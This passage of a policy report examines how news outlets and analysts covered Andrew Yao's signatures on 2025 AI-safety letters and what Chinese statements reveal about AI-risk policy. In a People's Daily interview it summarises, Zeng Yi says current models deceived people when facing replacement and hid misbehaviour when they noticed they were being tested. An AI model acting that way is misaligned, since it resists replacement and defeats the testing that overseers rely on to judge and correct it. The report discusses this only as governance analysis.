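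The superintelligence statement goes further beyond Yao's earlier positions, but its first condition, a scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence, is consistent with his worries about "a new species" and missing theoretical guarantees. The statement does not restrict AI tools, so it is also compatible with his enthusiasm for them.

In the *Science* paper, Yao and his co-authors asked governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt work on them if worrying abilities appeared, but otherwise development could go ahead. Under the statement he signed in October 2025, development could not begin until scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public consented. The requirement of public consent has no clear precedent in his known remarks, which are mostly about what scientists and governments should do.

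## How media and analysts reported the 2025 signatures

Few reports on the two 2025 letters mention Yao. In a sample of 13 pieces, 12 on the superintelligence statement and one on the Red Lines letter, only three name him. All three mention him briefly to show that Chinese scientists also signed, and they probably draw on the same Financial Times story. Analysts of Chinese AI policy take Yao's warnings seriously, but rely more on his speeches and positions than on his signatures.

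### News agencies and the trade press

Three large news agencies opened their stories about the superintelligence statement with Prince Harry. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), the Associated Press (AP) story that Fortune ran on the day of the launch, calls the signatories politically and geographically diverse. It names 15 of them, none from Asia.

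RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried the Agence France-Presse (AFP) version. *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) starts with Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, then turns to Hinton, Russell and Bengio. It ends with a reference to the previous month's Red Lines letter, but does not mention Yao.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, ran Bloomberg's report in its Asia edition as *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025). The article has a photograph of Harry and Meghan at the top and names no Chinese signatory. This is probably weak evidence of Chinese editorial policy, since newspapers often run agency copy unchanged.

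The agencies focused on the unlikely coalition. O'Brien treats Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as surprises and explains their presence as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters. FLI's Max Tegmark encouraged this angle. He told AP that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and told Bloomberg he was excited to see the concern "getting out of the nerd bubble". Yao, a professor of theoretical computer science, did not fit that story. He would have been more relevant to a story about agreement between Chinese and American scientists, but the agencies didn't write one.

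The trade press focused more on scientific credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) explains what Hinton and Bengio did for the field and that they shared a Turing Award. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also introduce them as Turing laureates. Even so, none of the three mentions that Yao, another laureate, signed. SiliconANGLE also misstates the request, since the statement doesn't ask anyone to suspend work on AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

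Jackson (2025) names Bengio, Hinton, Maria Ressa and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, an article about the Red Lines letter for the technology site eWeek. Jackson adds that some signatories had won the Turing Award and that others had worked for companies such as the Chinese search firm Baidu. The article does not name Yao, who won the Turing Award, or Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Yao's name was easy to find in the organisers' press release.

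Leaving out the Chinese signatories can give readers a false picture of who is worried. In a commentary for Asia Times, Jan Krikke attributes the superintelligence statement to "mostly Western public intellectuals" and contrasts their alarm with Chinese confidence that institutions can steer technology. "Mostly" may well be accurate, but Krikke presents this as a contrast between civilisations, rooted in Confucian and Daoist thought, and does not mention that prominent scientists in Beijing signed the same statement. Yao's signature doesn't refute a claim about what most Chinese policymakers think, but it does show that there is disagreement within China too.

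### The reports that name Yao

The Chinese-language outlet Phoenix reported the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025, relaying a Financial Times report. Its headline features Zhang as a former president of Baidu, and Yao's name comes at the end. Phoenix's editors may have thought a former head of a household-name company would attract more readers than a theorist, even one with a Turing Award.

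Asia Business Daily, a South Korean business newspaper, gave Yao's signature the most meaning. In its fifth paragraph, *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names him alongside Zhang and introduces him as a Turing Award winner and Tsinghua professor. The same sentence recalls that competition between the United States and China had intensified after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek shocked the world. The article thus uses the two names to show that some scientists on both sides of the rivalry want the same limit. This is fair, because the newspaper does not suggest that either man speaks for Beijing.

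The third mention is in *AI scientists, celebrities and global figures demand ban on superintelligence* (2025), an article by the web desk of the Pakistani broadcaster Hum News. Its second-to-last paragraph lists Yao and Zhang as Chinese scientists who signed, without giving their employers or mentioning Yao's award.

These three reports are probably not independent. Asia Business Daily quotes Tegmark as telling the Financial Times that people increasingly see the greatest threat as the machines themselves rather than rival companies or countries. Hum News has the same quotation in slightly different words, without crediting the newspaper. Both also say that more than 800 people signed, a figure that Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* attributes to the Financial Times. The simplest explanation is that a Financial Times reporter noticed the two Chinese names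 and other newsrooms copied that detail.

None of the three reports quotes Yao or explains why he signed.

### Chinese state media and Tsinghua

The most substantial Chinese discussion of the superintelligence statement appeared in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, on 9 January 2026, eleven weeks after the statement's launch. It was a conversation between the paper's commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Global Times website republished it. Peng and Zeng (2026) begin *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (roughly, "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") by noting that many scientists and well-known people in politics and business had signed the statement, but they do not name any signatories.

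Zeng is sympathetic to the signatories. He tells Peng that current models have deceived people when facing replacement and have hidden misbehaviour when they noticed they were being tested. He argues that this makes superintelligence more worrying still. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, will probably fail to keep superintelligence in line with human values. He would rather slow down a little and make safety solid than rush for quick results.

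The newspaper also softened the request, describing the statement as a call to 暂缓, or put off, the development of superintelligence, whereas the English text calls for a prohibition with no end date. Peng also places some of the blame on other countries, saying that certain developed countries have the accelerator pressed to the floor.

China Daily published a shorter English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in February. An editor's note mentions an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" and says that "some scientists" support it, again without naming them. The English version leaves out Peng's remark about the accelerator and Zeng's examples of deceptive models. In the Chinese version, Zeng says that developed countries with advanced technology have a particular duty to prevent reckless development, but the English version assigns that duty to countries with advanced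 AI, which would include China.

Tsinghua has publicised other warnings by its scientists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese news item from the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, names Yao in its headline and reports on the IDAIS meeting in London. The university's Institute for AI International Governance published Tsinghua AIIG's *Transcript of AI Scientist Panel*, in which the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan tells the American senator Bernie Sanders that international efforts have been insufficient and not very effective. No Tsinghua page about Yao's signatures on the 2025 letters has been found. The university may consider it bigger news when its professors help to run a meeting than when they sign a letter. It may also have preferred not to publicise a call for a prohibition that Bannon supported, but there is no direct evidence of that.

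| Piece | Date | Most prominent names | Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, eWeek (Red Lines) | 23 September 2025 | Bengio, Zaremba, Ressa, Hinton | Not named |
| O'Brien, AP | 22 October 2025 | Harry, Meghan, Bannon, Beck | Not named |
| RTHK, from AFP | 22 October 2025 | Harry, Branson, Bannon | Not named |
| China Daily, from Bloomberg | 22 October 2025 | Harry, Meghan, Bannon, Hinton | Not named |
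| SiliconANGLE | 22 October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio | Not named |
| CyberScoop | October 2025 | Harry, Meghan, Bengio, Hinton | Not named |
| The Decoder | Undated | Hinton, Bengio | Not named |
| Phoenix, from the Financial Times | 22 October 2025 | Zhang | At the end, among the signatories |
| Asia Business Daily | October 2025 | Wozniak, Rice, Bengio, Hinton | Fifth paragraph; Turing laureate at Tsinghua; shows Chinese support despite rivalry |
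| Hum News | 28 October 2025 | Bannon, Meghan, Fry, Harry | Near the end; a Chinese scientist; shows international support |
| Asia Times | Undated | Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak | Not named |
| Peng and Zeng, People's Daily | 9 January 2026 | No signatories | Not named |
| China Daily, interview excerpts | 13 February 2026 | No signatories | Not named |

This sample is too small to show what share of all coverage named Yao. Counting more articles might not help, because many are copies. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) are the AFP story under different headlines. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* opens almost word for word like the AP story, and Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reprints China Daily.

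The Chinese part of the sample is even weaker, because search engines index Chinese news sites unevenly and publishers sometimes remove pages. It can't show that Chinese media ignored Yao's signatures, let alone that anyone told them to.

### How analysts read the warnings

Singer and colleagues published the most often cited analysis of Yao's circle, a Carnegie study, in June 2025, before either letter appeared. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They conclude that CnAISDA gives a small but powerful group of experts a platform for their "authentic concern for frontier AI risks".

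They think this concern could reach policymakers because Chinese academics often bring ideas into government and advise senior leaders, and Tsinghua is especially well placed to do this. They also point to changes in official language. At a July 2024 meeting, Party leaders set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had also signed domestic safety commitments.

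The timing is suggestive, but it can't alone show that Yao and his colleagues caused any of this. Chinese leaders could have become more worried because AI systems were improving quickly. Singer and colleagues claim only that Yao's group may be influencing them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is more optimistic. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence of a desire to coordinate. It counts Yao, Xue and Zeng among the leaders of CnAISDA and says that all three have expressed concern about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI". It cites Yao's June 2025 warning about deceptive models. It mentions that Zeng signed the pause letter and the CAIS statement, but not that Yao signed the 2025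 letters, which came out months before the memo.

The memo is a useful collection of quotations, but it is one-sided because it does not weigh the promising statements against any contrary ones. It also dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025 instead of February.

The quoted officials and scientists talk about AI risk differently. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control and said that AI must be "always under human control". Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, said in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Only the academics in the memo mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence, and none of the officials asks for a prohibition. The officials' language is therefore fairly close to that of the Red Lines letter and much further from that of the Statement on Superintelligence.

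An earlier comparison of the US and China has a similar limit. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) found that experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control, and described the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk as an influential minority. But Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are. They also note that the collection doesn't show what policymakers discuss in private.

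### Whether the signatures say anything about Chinese policy

Some evidence suggests that Chinese warnings are meant for foreigners. Singer and colleagues observe that CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. They suspect the government backed the association mainly to have a place in international discussions. The two letters Yao signed fit this pattern, as Western nonprofits organised both.

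*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, an essay on the Logogram blog, replies to the claim that such warnings are a trick to make foreigners slow down. It examines three other scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, mostly through Chinese sources. Many of these sources are speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so the people hearing the warnings would mainly be Chinese.

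That answer works well for the scientists it covers, but only partly for Yao. He spoke about elimination in Shanghai, though the conference was international. Tsinghua reported his IDAIS work in Chinese, and the Chinese text of the Oxford statement was firmer about existential risk than the English. A campaign aimed at foreigners would more naturally have put the stronger wording in English. Coverage of his 2025 signatures differs, because Phoenix's is the only known Chinese-language report that names him.

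The essay also considers less flattering motives. Some experts may repeat a message they have been told to promote, and others may want to join what it calls "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries". The essay treats the second motive as more likely when someone's interest in safety is recent and shallow. That makes it a weaker explanation for Yao, who had been helping to run IDAIS for two years before he signed the letters.

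Huang's case shows that a signature is a poor guide to what someone will do. He signed the 2023 pause letter but later argued that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research. Zhou leads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so its research is better evidence of his priorities than any letter.

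The Chinese authorities evidently tolerated Yao's opinion on superintelligence, though they may not share it. He signed a call to prohibit superintelligence and was still speaking at a major state-backed conference nine months later. According to the essay, experts have considerable freedom to comment where the leadership has not settled on a clear position, but sensible ones avoid contradicting Party guidelines.

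The Chinese government's priorities are harder to reconcile with the letters. Singer and colleagues think its leaders mainly want AI to drive economic growth, and that CnAISDA represents a minority view. That assessment was still plausible in September 2026, when CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

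In November, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Yao had said much the same in Shanghai more than two years earlier. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

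Chinese companies show little sign of slowing down either. Zhipu, which signed the Red Lines letter under its international name, Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reports. The plan comes close to what one of the organisers' suggested red lines would forbid, though it doesn't break any promise.
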